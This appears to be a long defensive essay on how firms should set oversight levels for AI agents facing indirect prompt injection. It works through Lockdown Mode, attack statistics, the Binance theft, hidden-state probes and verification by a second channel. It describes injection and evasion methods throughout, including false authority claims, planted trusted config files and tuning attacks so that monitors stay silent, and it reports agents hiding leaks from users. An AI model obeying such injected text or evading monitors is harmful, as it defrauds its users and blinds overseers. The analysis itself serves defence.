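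Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, welcomes the design and relates it to what he calls the lethal trifecta of private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out, a combination close to the one in Meta's Rule of Two. Lockdown Mode mostly removes the way to send data out, but leaves the private data and untrusted text in place. An injection in an uploaded invoice could still lead ChatGPT to tell a clerk that the invoice is genuine. If the clerk then paid it, the attacker would get the money without any data leaving. OpenAI warns that a hidden instruction can still make an answer wrong, and that data may still leak through apps the administrator has enabled.

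There are also ways around the setting. It doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and users with personal accounts can switch it off for a single chat. This is convenient when a task needs the live web, but users are most likely to switch it off when a document or website seems to require it, and an attacker may have written that content.

OpenAI introduced "Elevated Risk" labels at the same time. They appear beside certain features in ChatGPT, Codex and the Atlas browser, and describe what the feature does and its risks. When a developer gives Codex access to the internet, the settings screen shows the warning next to a list of permitted websites. Only the list restricts the agent. The label describes the feature rather than the current situation, so it doesn't change during a wave of attacks. OpenAI plans to remove each label once its safeguards have made the feature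 safe enough for general use. The airport alerts suggest that people will stop noticing the labels well before then.

### What evidence could set the level

The most obvious evidence is how often attacks occur. *AI Security Report 2026* (2026), from the research arm of the security company Check Point, reports that detections of longer malicious prompts rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, approaching 1 per cent of all prompts the company observed. That implies about 0.2 per cent in March.

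Check Point Research counted long malicious prompts, though news reports have presented its figure as the rate of indirect prompt injection. The firm infers that many of these prompts were indirect because long ones are more typical of attacks hidden in documents and web pages. The figure also depends on the detector. A detector that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of harmless prompts would produce the same share if there were no attacks, and an improved detector would show a rise even if attackers had done nothing new. A fivefold rise in two months is still hard to dismiss, and it fits with the hidden instructions that other security firms found in web pages and invoices later in the year.

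If the same share of emails contained attacks, an agent that reads 200 emails a day would have had a 33 per cent chance of meeting at least one attack on a given day in March (1 − 0.998²⁰⁰) and an 87 per cent chance in May (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). Such an agent should expect attacks at either rate, so a monthly industry average is of little use for deciding whether to have defences, though it may help a company decide how many people to assign to reviews.

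An average can also hide large differences between companies. If 5 per cent of companies received malicious prompts at a rate of 15 per cent and the rest at about 0.26 per cent, the average would be 1 per cent, but no company would have that rate. The same report's figures by industry measure how employees use AI tools rather than how often companies are attacked. Its finding that 5.91 per cent of prompts in business services were high-risk refers to employees putting sensitive data into those tools.

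The type of site or sender may be a better guide to the threat level. Anyone can write to a public mailbox or comment on a web page, while only employees can edit an internal document. This information is available before the first attack, and it changes only when someone changes who has access.

The threat level also depends on whether the user is a likely target. OpenAI relies on this when it recommends Lockdown Mode to executives. This evidence changes slowly, but it can be strong. The cryptocurrency exchange Binance says it detected and prevented 57 suspected North Korean threats in 2026 up to early November, or about one every five or six days. A company targeted that often can tell that its threat level is high without a monthly report.

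### How attackers respond

A threat level can change where attackers go. Suppose a reviewer catches 80 per cent of the attacks he sees, and the company reviews 90 per cent of payments prompted by strangers' emails but only 10 per cent of those prompted by known suppliers' emails. An attack from a stranger's account then has a 28 per cent chance of getting through (1 − 0.9 × 0.8), and one from a supplier's hijacked account has a 92 per cent chance (1 − 0.1 × 0.8). An attacker who knows or guesses this will try to hijack a supplier's account.

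The company's statistics will then be misleading. Out of 100 attacks from strangers, it would have caught 72. If all 100 move to suppliers' accounts, it will catch 8. A monitoring service that sets the level by counting detections would report that attacks had fallen by almost nine-tenths and might recommend fewer reviews. To correct this, the company can divide the number of detections by the chance of detection, which gives 100 attacks in both cases (72/0.72 and 8/0.08). If it reviews nothing from suppliers, it can't make this correction, and the setting will look safe because no attacks are detected.

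Attackers already look for sources that agents trust. Check Point Research found that the lasting way around a model's safeguards is now to plant a configuration file that the agent loads and trusts in each session. The attackers in that research were misusing agents for their own operations, but the same method could work against a company whose agent treats its project files as safe.

An attacker can also raise the threat level on purpose. If one suspicious email puts the invoice agent on full manual approval for 24 hours, an attacker can keep it there all year with little effort by sending one every day. That may be enough for someone who only wants to disrupt the business. A thief could use the same emails to get the rule abolished, because managers will be inclined to switch it off after weeks of false alarms. Real attacks would also be harder to spot among hundreds of approval requests.

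The response to an alarm should therefore be narrow. A suspicious email is a reason to quarantine that email and hold payments that depend on its sender, but it is a weak reason to stop payments based on the company's own ledger. A broader restriction should require evidence an outsider can't easily fake, such as a confirmed break-in or a warning from a bank.

### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, which North Korea denies. The next day, Binance's *Security Incident Update* pointed to an engineer's compromised laptop. The Korea Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026), a Reuters story, summarises a fuller account from early November. Hackers had compromised one employee's computer in June and a second in September, the second through a job interview with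 a fictitious company. On 20 October, nine days before the theft, they used a compromised computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to gain control of two more engineers' machines.

Those steps took place inside the company, on employees' machines and with a tool the company had provided. If the threat level had been based on the type of sender, this setting would have been rated safe. Segal, who runs a security firm, said in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that only the use of the victim's own AI was new and that none of the other steps required a model. He lists reused passwords and an overly broad permission among those other steps.

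It is unclear how much the AI tool contributed. EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year's AI Push* (2026) reports that, according to co-chief executive He Yi, Binance had loosened some permissions during the year's push to adopt AI and was tightening them again. InternetUA's *Binance пов'язала злам на $6,3 млрд із надмірними дозволами для ШІ* (2026) reports a stronger claim from her, that the theft might be linked to overly broad access granted along with the AI tools, but adds that nobody has yet established the final technical cause. The case is good evidence that a company should not stop checking activity just because it comes from inside, especially if hackers target the company every week, but it does not prove that an AI agent caused the loss.

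Binance also had warnings. It discovered the June break-in, replaced the computer and changed the passwords, but by then the hackers had learned who worked on the team that manages its cryptocurrency wallets. That would have justified months of stricter limits for everyone on the team and for any AI tool that could reach their machines.

A threat level that rises only after an alarm would have risen too late on the day of the theft. The hackers emptied five wallets of one currency in four minutes. Binance received an internal alert and moved to suspend withdrawals, but this did not stop all the unauthorised transfers. They continued for nearly four hours, at an average loss of about $26 million a minute, while Binance had to work out new procedures for revoking the hackers' authorisations. Binance eventually had about $2.85 billion frozen.

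Some of the best evidence for raising a threat level comes from employees, and they may have reasons to withhold it. Segal points out that someone who ran a malicious file during a job interview can't report it without admitting they were looking for another job. He advises companies to promise in advance not to punish such reports, though he has no information that fear of punishment played a part at Binance. After the theft, according to InternetUA, Binance staged a fake phishing attack on its staff, formally warned the seven who failed, and told them they could be fired if they failed again. This may make people more careful, but it could also make them slower to report a real mistake.

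### When review deters an attacker

Lower threat levels often rely on spot checks. Tax offices and ticket inspectors also use them, checking a small share of people and punishing those they catch. Game theorists model this as an inspection game, and a simple version shows whether spot checks can work for agents.

Suppose the company reviews an action with probability p, and a review catches an attack with probability r. The attacker gains G if the company misses the attack and loses P if it catches him. The chance of being caught is p × r, so his expected profit is

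(1 − pr)G − prP

An attack stops being worthwhile when this is zero or less, which requires

p ≥ G/(r(G + P))

Suppose a dishonest employee could gain €50,000 by slipping a false invoice past the agent. If he is caught, he loses his job and perhaps his liberty, which he values at €450,000. With r at 0.8, the company has to review at least 50,000/(0.8 × 500,000), or 12.5 per cent, of payments to deter him.

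A stranger abroad who sends the same invoice by email loses only a throwaway account worth €100 if the company catches him. The review rate needed to deter him is 50,000/(0.8 × 50,100), or about 125 per cent, which is impossible. Because the review rate p can't exceed 1, deterrence works only if the penalty P is at least G(1 − r)/r. With r at 0.8, the penalty would have to be at least a quarter of the prize G, or €12,500. When P is near zero, no review rate deters the attacker unless reviews are almost perfect.

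Each attempt also costs the stranger something, whether or not it succeeds. If P is zero, even reviewing everything deters him only when an attempt costs at least G(1 − r), here €10,000. An attack written once and emailed to a thousand companies costs far less than that per company.

Reviews still help against someone they can't deter, but only by stopping his attacks. The 12.5 per cent review rate that keeps the employee honest would stop 10 per cent of the stranger's attacks (0.125 × 0.8). Reviewing every payment would stop 80 per cent. The review also has to happen before the money leaves, because an audit a month later may deter an employee but can't stop a stranger who has already moved the funds.

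The same reasoning limits how much a company can relax its reviews in places that are harder for attackers to reach. Let c be the extra cost of attacking through a supplier's account instead of a new one. If P is zero, the attacker has no reason to switch as long as the two review rates differ by no more than c/(rG). If hijacking a supplier's account costs an extra €10,000 and the prize is €50,000, the rates can differ by 0.25, so a company that reviews 90 per cent of payments requested in strangers' emails should review at least 65 per cent of those requested in suppliers' emails. The permissible difference shrinks towards zero as the prize grows, since even months of preparation and a fake company with its own chief executive are a small expense compared with a prize in the billions.

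The model leaves out a good deal. Attackers don't know p or r exactly, some of them care about more than money, and police occasionally catch people who steal online. But P would change the result only if it were far larger than it usually is for an anonymous attacker.

### What a "safe" setting still needs

A threat level is most useful for deciding when a person should review an action. Suppose a review costs €5 of a clerk's time, q is the share of proposed payments that an attacker has arranged, and r is the share of those that a review would catch. Reviewing a payment of L euros is worthwhile if q × r × L is greater than €5. If r is 0.8 and q is one in 10,000, payments above €62,500 are worth reviewing. If q rises fivefold, the threshold falls to €12,500. The rise changes the decision only for payments between those amounts, because larger ones were already worth reviewing and smaller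 ones still aren't.

Checks by ordinary software use almost no resources, so there is no reason to relax them when the threat level is low. For the invoice agent, these checks include looking up account numbers in the ledger and enforcing the daily cap on payments made without approval.

The company also needs to review some of the remaining actions at random to check, at least roughly, whether the setting is still safe. If it reviews 50 payments a week and finds nothing wrong for six weeks, the upper bound on q is 3/(300 × 0.8), or 1.25 per cent, by the rule of three. To rule out a rate of one in 2,000, it would need 7,500 clean reviews, which would take almost three years. Random reviews can reveal that attackers have moved into a supposedly safe channel in large numbers, but to detect smaller changes the company depends on warnings from banks, security firms and other companies.

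Nobody should be able to lower the threat level through the agent, just as a downloaded project can't add to auto mode's list of trusted destinations. Software may raise the level automatically, but only a person working outside the agent's session should be able to lower it below the normal setting, and that person should not act on a request relayed by the agent.

Finally, someone has to be able to withdraw the agent's access within minutes, even in a setting where nobody expects to need to. A company can practise this at a quiet time by revoking the invoice agent's payment rights and checking that queued payments stop too.

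## Whether an agent can tell that it is under attack

Banks and security firms can warn a company that attacks are becoming more common, but the agent reads the email that contains the attack. If the agent could reliably recognise attacks, the company could tighten the agent's limits only when one occurred. Irarrázaval's assistant came close to recognising one when it concluded from the volume of emails that it was facing a security exercise.

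Suppose a stranger's invoice contains a hidden instruction to pay a new account. The agent processing it may have different internal activations than it would for an ordinary invoice, and a program could use that difference to detect the attack. The agent may also conclude explicitly, in its reasoning or in a message to the user, that someone is attacking it. And it may respond safely by not paying. Any of these can happen without the others.

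A safe response to an attack is easy to observe, but it reveals little about whether the agent recognized the attack. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) describes a test where a tool result told Anthropic's Haiku model to change access permissions. The agent left the permissions alone and reported that the audit was complete. The paper describes this as consistent with a principled rejection, although the agent never mentioned the instruction. It could also have been what the paper calls an incidental bypass, in which an agent ignores an injection because it is unrelated to the task. An agent that is safe only for that reason would be more vulnerable to an instruction that fits its task, such as one to change the account on an invoice it is about to pay.

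### A trace in the hidden states

As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, w holds the weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Researchers set w and b by training the probe on examples with known answers. The probe only reads the hidden state, so it doesn't affect what the model does.

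Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, trained probes on eight open-weight models ranging from 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. The training data came from agents working on AgentDojo, the benchmark on which Costa and colleagues tested FIDES. The probe read the agent's hidden state just before the first token of each reply. Each example was labeled "yes" if the latest tool result contained an injection, whether or not the agent then obeyed it.

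Dong and colleagues combined four sets of tasks, six ways of presenting an attack and four sets of developer instructions. They trained the probes on 8 combinations and tested them on 16 others that shared no task set, attack or instructions with the training data. The AUROC, which is the probability that a probe scores a random attack above a random harmless item, was between 0.934 and 0.979, depending on the model. Probes with random weights scored 0.46 to 0.59, which is close to chance. The figures are slightly inflated because Dong and colleagues used the test results to choose the best layer for each model.

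The probe for Qwen3-8B, a small model, worked about as well on other models' transcripts as those models' own probes did. A company whose agent runs on a closed model may therefore be able to pass the same emails through a small open model and probe that instead.

Dong and colleagues also tested two adaptive attacks on two of the models. In the first, another model rewrote the injection until the agent followed it. One successful rewrite was a landlord's letter that listed a password change alongside a rent increase as things the tenant had to do. In the second, the injection asked the model not to represent the attack internally. The probes still scored between 0.956 and 1.000. But neither test shows how a probe would perform against someone trying to evade it, because the rewrites were meant only to fool the agent and the rewriting model received no feedback from the probe. Dong and colleagues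 acknowledge this limit.

### Noticing without acting

An agent can obey an attack even when its internal activations clearly indicate one. The probe detected attacks on Qwen3-8B with an AUROC of 0.976, yet injections that reached this agent succeeded 24.1 per cent of the time. Dong and colleagues call this a knowledge–action gap.

GPT-5.4 judged 634 turns in which an injection had reached Qwen3-8B and the probe had detected it. In 30.9 per cent of the turns, the agent didn't consider the risk at all in its written reasoning. In 47.0 per cent, it recognised the risk but didn't defend itself successfully, and in some of these it carried out part of the attacker's task. It explicitly made a defensive judgement and acted safely in only 22.1 per cent.

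Not all of the other 78 per cent of turns led to a successful attack. Of the 140 turns with a successful defence, 130 came from runs in which the attack failed. Those 130 were 47.8 per cent of the turns in such runs, so the runs had about 272 turns altogether. In the other 142 or so, the agent did not successfully defend itself. It may have done so at another turn, or it may have been lucky.

Qwen3-8B is also a weak model, and the judged turns came from some of the hardest attacks. Injections that reached the agent succeeded only 1.5 per cent of the time against Kimi-K3 and 0.4 per cent against GLM-5.2, the two largest models in the study.

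Older models rarely expressed suspicion. In *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* (Zhu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), injections hijacked Qwen-2.5-14B in 97.4 per cent of 576 banking scenarios. A search for words such as "suspicious" found resistance in only 6.2 per cent of the hijacked runs. In 66.1 per cent the agent complied with no sign of hesitation, and in 10.9 per cent it acknowledged the injection or presented it as part of the user's task. A keyword search is a crude measure, however, and models were less certain of their next words in hijacked runs than in normal ones, even when their text expressed no doubt.

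A probe may be able to read information in a model's hidden states that the model does not use. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, tested this by editing hidden states and checking whether the agent's next action changed. In controlled tests, a probe could distinguish instructions from data at earlier layers than the ones where edits strongly affected the choice of tool. On AgentDojo, edits at the injected text or just before the action reduced the attack success rate, but edits at random positions had little effect.

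The timing of the agent's decision matters too. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, replayed AgentDojo runs up to the moment an agent read an injection, then let it continue several times from the same point. If s is the situation at that moment, p(s) the chance that the agent eventually obeys, and y the overall rate of obedience, the share of the outcome that is already settled when the agent reads the injection is

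V = Var[p(s)] / (y(1 − y))

V measures how much the situation determines whether an agent obeys. It is 1 if the agent always obeys in half of the situations and never in the rest, and 0 if it obeys half the time in every situation. For Qwen3-8B, V was 0.91 when the model acted without first writing out its reasoning and 0.62 when it reasoned, so the situation determined less of the outcome with reasoning. Reasoning lowered the attack success rate for Qwen3 but raised it for Gemini 2.5 Flash and one of Nvidia's Nemotron models.

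When an agent reads an injection, no monitor can predict the part of the outcome that the agent decides later. A company shouldn't wait for that decision before limiting the agent, because an agent that doesn't reason may act immediately. In the banking tasks, 29 per cent of the successful attacks on Qwen3-8B without reasoning took effect in the same step that the agent read the injection. It is safer to base the limits on whether the agent has been exposed to an injection, which a probe can detect before the agent does anything.

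### A warning in the agent's reasoning

Dong and colleagues apply their remedy for the gap at that moment. When the probe's score passes 0.5, software begins the agent's reasoning with a few prewritten sentences. They state that the agent has just seen untrusted content that may contain an injected task, that it must not carry out any such task, and that it will take only facts from the content. The warning stays in use for the next three turns. Auto mode's input screening also adds a warning when it finds a suspicious page, but places it outside the model's reasoning.

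The table compares this method with simpler ones. In each cell, the first figure is the success rate of a set of difficult attacks, and the second is the share of ordinary tasks completed when there is no attack.

| Model | No defence | Reminder after every tool result | Warning in every turn | Warning when the probe fires |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2%, 65.6% | 18.2%, 68.0% | 3.6%, 54.3% | 2.9%, 69.1% |
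| Qwen3.5-27B | 34.6%, 92.4% | 0.1%, 89.0% | 0.0%, 82.4% | 0.0%, 89.7% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 44.0%, 70.6% | 15.0%, 66.3% | 7.0%, 56.0% | 7.0%, 66.8% |

Showing the warning in every turn stopped nearly as many attacks as showing it only when the probe triggered it, but interfered with ordinary work. The probe helped mainly by keeping the warning out of most harmless turns. On Qwen3.5-27B, the probe made little difference because a plain reminder after every tool result worked almost as well.

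The results for the permanent warning are also evidence that the agents could identify an injected task when prompted to look for one. The warning was there whether or not an attack was present, so it gave the agent no information about whether it was under attack. Qwen3-8B still went from obeying nearly half of the attacks to fewer than one in 25.

An agent can still carry out an attack after being warned. In 4,260 runs at various thresholds, 108 attacks succeeded although the warning had appeared. In one, the user had asked for a well-rated French restaurant in Paris. In its reasoning, the agent restated the request correctly, chose a restaurant and mentioned nothing else. It then sent an email to the attacker. For the invoice agent, a program that withdraws its payment rights when the probe fires would be safer than a reminder not to misuse them.

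### Probes that learn the conversation

False alarms do more harm when they cause an agent to lose rights, so it matters what a probe has learned to detect. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, studied an agent that reads screenshots. Their probe distinguished pages with a malicious banner from clean pages almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.998. When they replaced the banner's words with gibberish of the same length, in the same place and font, the probe could not reliably tell the malicious banner from the gibberish. The experiment had only 20 test cases and could have missed a moderate difference, but much of the original score evidently came from the presence of a banner rather than its wording.

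Dong and colleagues replied that such shortcuts are mostly a problem of small datasets. Li and colleagues had 80 recorded runs, while Dong and colleagues usually had tens of thousands per model. As they enlarged the training set, the gap between a probe's scores on its training data and on unfamiliar combinations shrank. A probe trained on AgentDojo also scored 0.965 on two other benchmarks.

This answer works only for shortcuts that are absent from the test data. If attacks tend to arrive at the same point in a conversation in both training and test runs, a probe can rely on position and do equally well on both.

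Kale and Vishwanath (2026) found that problem in October, in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*. They trained a classifier on seven numbers, four for how far the conversation had progressed and three for the lengths of the prompt and the tool results. Without any information about the meaning of the text or the model's hidden states, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 in the standard evaluation. The four position numbers alone gave an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.86, and length helped because an injection makes a tool result longer.

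Kale and Vishwanath then compared each attack with harmless cases from the same point in the same task. In one task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. The attack adds a block of text to the bill that appears to be signed by the user and requests a transfer to another account. The attack's "clean twin" is the bill without the block. A "look-alike" keeps the block and the signature but replaces the request with a notice that a meeting has moved. A third control contains a harmless instruction to a human reader, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop. They also included a real attack with its formatting removed, which a good probe should still flag.

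The table shows the median share of cases flagged at the default threshold across six open models. The standard probe follows Dong and colleagues' method. For the retrained probe, Kale and Vishwanath added clean twins and look-alikes to the training data as harmless examples and unformatted attacks as harmful ones. They also used a slightly different classifier.

| Case | Standard, familiar applications | Retrained, familiar applications | Standard, new applications | Retrained, new applications |
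| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean twin | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Harmless look-alike | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instruction | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Attack without formatting | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |

A probe can still detect attacks under these controls. The standard probe ranked an attack above its clean twin with an AUROC of 0.87 in familiar applications and 0.90 in new ones. Retraining raised these figures to 0.98 and 0.92. AgentDojo reuses the attacker's account number and email address within an application, so the 0.98 may be partly due to the probe having learned those strings. The new applications contain none of them, so 0.92 is the more trustworthy figure.

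At the default threshold, however, the standard probe would send about 315,000 of every million tool results in familiar applications to a second, slower check, compared with 74,000 for the retrained probe. If each check takes a second, that is 88 hours of checking compared with 21. A company could tolerate either rate if a false alarm only added a few sentences to the agent's reasoning, but the standard probe would make the invoice agent useless if each false alarm froze its payment rights.

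Raising the threshold removes much of the problem. Kale and Vishwanath also set the threshold so that each probe flagged 1 per cent of a new application's normal tool results. The standard probe then caught 87 per cent of the attacks that had fooled the agent, and the retrained probe caught 74 per cent. With a threshold carried over from the training applications, the standard probe caught 80 per cent and the retrained probe 82 per cent. The retrained probe is therefore not always better, and a company would have to compare the two on its own traffic. The share of alarms that are genuine would also depend on how common attacks are.

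A simple classifier that counted words in the latest tool result, without access to any model, separated attacks from their clean counterparts at least as well as the probes did. It was worse at finding unformatted attacks, and its threshold didn't carry over to new applications. But its success is a reason to doubt that the probes detect knowledge of an attack. A model's hidden state has to represent the text it has just read, so a probe may be detecting an attack's typical wording even if the model hasn't judged the text to be an attack.

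Dong and colleagues looked for such a judgement by testing 128 possible explanations of the probe's scores. For each one, they placed a two-choice question at the start of the model's reasoning and measured how likely the model was to choose each answer. The presence of a prompt-injection risk was not the best match for any model. For Qwen3-8B, the best match was that a tool output contained a directive about how to respond. Real invoices contain such directives too, which may explain why harmless instructions caused so many false alarms. For the three models that resisted attacks best, the best match concerned the risk that injected instructions would influence the planned response. Eight models are too few to show that this made those three safer, but a model that connects the danger to its own next action seems more likely to avoid it.

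### One false clause

The attacks in these tests contained an instruction plainly out of place, but OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation fraudsters use on people. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) describes a documented attack through GitHub, where programmers report faults as "issues". The injection looked like an ordinary issue, and the user had asked the agent to deal with it.

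An agent can't protect itself by ignoring every instruction it reads, because it may have to follow some of them to finish the user's task. *RAISED* (2026) gives the example of a message that says "to confirm, enter the code sent to your inbox".

To study attacks without suspicious wording, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian created 4,200 pairs of business emails for *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026). The emails in each pair differed in a single clause. In one pair, a contracts department sends a revised supplier agreement. One version falsely says that company policy has already authorised the recipient's email assistant to send acknowledgements. The other says that an automated reply would be fine. Two of Meta's injection classifiers, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, scored AUROCs of 0.43 and 0.59 at distinguishing the versions, where 0.5 is chance.

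The classifiers could not determine whether the email's claim of authority was true, because they received the email without the user's instructions, and companies do sometimes authorise assistants to send acknowledgements. A better classifier could learn to recognise such claims, but it would also flag the true ones.

An agent has more information, because it also has the user's request. When the user had asked only for a summary, Llama 3.3 70B still replied to 54.0 per cent of the emails with the false claim and 49.8 per cent of the neutral ones. The false claim added only about four percentage points, so most of the failures came from the agent replying without permission regardless of what the email said. SecAlign, a version of the same model trained to resist prompt injection, did worse, replying to 88.2 and 85.1 per cent respectively.

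Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian then gave both models 4,300 emails containing injections written by people, and asked for a summary with an alert for anything suspicious. Neither model sent an email. The base model flagged 89.8 per cent of the injections, but SecAlign flagged only 54.6 per cent. Training to resist injections seems to have made SecAlign more likely to ignore them without raising an alert. The test covered only one pair of models, so other training methods may not have this effect. But a company that switched to SecAlign would get fewer warnings from its agent and might conclude that attacks had become less common.

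In a further test, an automated attacker that revised its emails after each failure could nearly always persuade an assistant that had resisted the original versions.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian explain these failures with contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum published in 2004. In this theory, the norms of a setting determine whether it is appropriate to share information. These norms concern the sender, the receiver, the person the information is about, the type of information and the conditions for sharing it, which Nissenbaum calls the transmission principle. For example, a laboratory may send a blood test result to the patient's doctor but not to the patient's employer.

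The same five questions apply to actions. For a payment, the invoice agent would have to establish who requested it, who will receive it, whose money it is, what kind of payment it is and who approved it. An email that falsely claims the finance manager's approval gives the agent false information about who approved the payment, while one that imitates the manager gives it false information about who requested it. Every word in such an email can be ordinary, so a detector that looks for strange text can miss it.

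### When a false context looks like a true one

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian derive an impossibility argument from this. Suppose a supplier's real email account sends the invoice agent a message saying that the supplier has changed banks and that the finance manager has approved the new account. The message may be true, or a thief may have taken over the supplier's account and written it. Without other information, the agent observes the same thing in both cases.

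Let p be the probability that the agent pays after reading this message. It has to be the same in both situations, because the agent can't tell them apart. If the message is false, the agent makes a mistake with probability p, by paying. If it is true, the agent makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, by refusing. The two probabilities always add up to 1:

p + (1 − p) = 1

Suppose a thief and a supplier send an agent identical messages, and the agent lets such a message through with probability p. It wrongly accepts the thief's message with probability p and wrongly blocks the supplier's with probability 1 − p, so at least one of these error rates is a half or more. A fixed rule makes p either 0 or 1, so it either blocks the supplier's message or lets the thief's through. More intelligence wouldn't help, since the message doesn't reveal who sent it.

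The proof is sound, but it supports a narrower claim than the paper's title suggests. The theorem applies only where two such situations exist, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian don't claim to show that they exist in every deployment. They argue that such situations will become more common as agents work more independently. That is plausible for an assistant that handles a manager's whole inbox, but an agent that pays only open orders to accounts already on file can check everything it needs in the ledger.

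One mistake is also more harmful than the other. Delaying a payment to a new account until tomorrow may annoy a supplier, while paying a thief could lose the company €50,000. A rule against paying any new account based on an email blocks all of these attacks, and the company can tolerate the delays. So the argument establishes only that an agent working alone can't avoid both kinds of mistake, not that agents must fall for prompt injection.

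An email can also appeal to the user's interests. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian describe one that asks the assistant to confirm a meeting because an important client has been waiting since Monday and may leave. If that is true, confirming helps the user. Such claims are harder to check than a bank account, because there is no record of how impatient a client is. The company can still decide in advance which actions urgency may never justify.

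Users can supply some of the missing facts that an agent needs to tell authorised requests from unauthorised ones. In 100 scenarios, a colleague's email contained one request that the user had authorised and another, to write to an outsider, that the user had not authorised. GPT-5.4 wrote to the outsider in 34 per cent of the scenarios, and GPT-5.2 in 65 per cent. When the user added that messages to outsiders needed personal approval, the rates fell to zero for GPT-5.4 and 12 per cent for GPT-5.2.

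*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) goes further, arguing that safety depends on whether an action stays within the authority the user granted, and that something outside the model must enforce this because the model's inputs don't contain that information. This is too strong as a general claim, since users do write down some of their limits. But it fits the coding agents that Yang and colleagues tested, which mostly broke rules they hadn't been told.

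### Asking through a separate channel

The agent in the theorem can only act or refuse. A real agent can also hold the payment while someone checks the claim. A clerk could phone the supplier at the number in the ledger, not the one in the email, and ask whether the bank details have changed.

Suppose the clerk wrongly approves 2 per cent of the false changes and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the genuine ones. If the agent pays only after the clerk approves, its error probabilities are the same as the clerk's. They add up to 7 per cent, whereas without the call they had to add up to 100 per cent. The theorem still applies to cases where the thief has fooled the clerk as well, but there are far fewer of those.

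This works only if the attacker doesn't control the second channel. Replying to the supplier's email would be useless, because the thief would answer. A cryptographic signature proves which account sent a message, but a thief who has taken over that account may be able to sign messages too. The finance manager can confirm whether she approved the change, but not whether the new bank account belongs to the supplier, so the clerk may need to call both her and the supplier.

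When an action needs the user's confirmation, the agent shouldn't be the one to describe it. In a training example in *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026), an agent reads an injected instruction, presents it to its user as a legitimate request, and asks whether to proceed. A busy user might well say yes. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) warns that an agent may also follow an instruction from a document but attribute it to the user's prompt. The approval screen should therefore take the account number and its source from the software's own records. For the invoice agent, the screen could show that the account first appeared in an email received that morning.

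Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian object that attackers can invent an unlimited variety of false contexts, while each method of verification covers only some of them. But a company only has to check the facts on which a harmful action depends, not every claim in an email. For a payment, these are just the account, the amount, the order and the approval. The objection is stronger for open-ended work. If a manager tells an assistant to answer whatever looks urgent, the facts that matter differ from one email to the next, and confirming them all would take longer than answering the emails.

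### Alarms and all-clears

An alarm from the agent or a probe can justify tightening the agent's limits. If the alarm is false, the company loses a few minutes of a clerk's time. The response should be narrow, as with alarms from outside. A program outside the model should apply the restriction, because an agent can recognise an attack and carry it out anyway.

An agent's report that nothing is wrong should not loosen its limits, because a hijacked agent may give the same report. In the public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, an attack had to succeed and leave no sign in the agent's final reply. Participants managed this 8,648 times. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) found only one successful attack in its tests of leading models. In that case, the agent leaked the data and told the user only that the task had succeeded.

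How much an agent's silence is worth depends on how often it misses attacks. If the agent misses a share m of attacks and raises a false alarm on a share f of harmless emails, its silence multiplies the odds of an attack by

m / (1 − f)

The base model in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's test missed 10.2 per cent of the injections. If it raised no false alarms, then when it flagged nothing, the odds of an attack would fall to about a tenth of what they were before. SecAlign missed 45.4 per cent, so under the same assumption the odds would fall only to a little under half. These figures hold for a fixed collection of attacks. An attacker who can practise on the same model will send only the emails that it doesn't flag. The miss rate for those emails is close to 1, so the lack of a flag barely changes the odds of an attack.

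A probe's failure to flag an attack has the same weakness, even though a probe doesn't rely on the agent's honesty. The attacker's text shapes the hidden states that the probe reads. Kale and Vishwanath cite research in which attackers who knew about a probe found inputs whose hidden states looked harmless. Neither they nor Dong and colleagues tested their own probes against such attacks.

An alarm from the agent is more trustworthy than the absence of one. An attacker who wants the company's money has no reason to cause an alarm but does have a reason to prevent one, and he can try to do that in how he writes the email that the agent is judging.

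A company can still give an agent some credit for detecting attacks well. If outside testers have measured how often it misses attacks by people trying to evade it, that result belongs in its track record, and the company can consider it when setting the agent's normal limits. The testers should run each attack several times, since Jia and colleagues found that two runs of the same task can disagree up to 35 per cent of the time when an agent reasons before acting. After the limits are set, the agent's assessment of a particular email should only be able to make them stricter. For example, a clerk should still have to phone the supplier to check new bank details even if the agent says they look genuine.

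## What stricter oversight achieves once it is switched on

An alarm helps a company only if the restrictions that follow would stop an attack. The obvious restrictions are making the agent ask a person more often, having another model review its actions, taking away some of its tools, cutting it off from the network, restarting it in a fresh session, and stopping it altogether.

| Response | What it prevents | What it costs | Must anyone recognise the attack? |
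| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More approval requests | Actions that the person refuses | The person's time, and attention for later requests | Yes, the person must |
| Review by another model | Actions that the model judges dangerous or unrequested | Computing time and some blocked harmless actions | It must recognise a bad action, but not what caused it |
| Fewer tools | Everything that needs a missing tool | Some tasks wait for a person | No |
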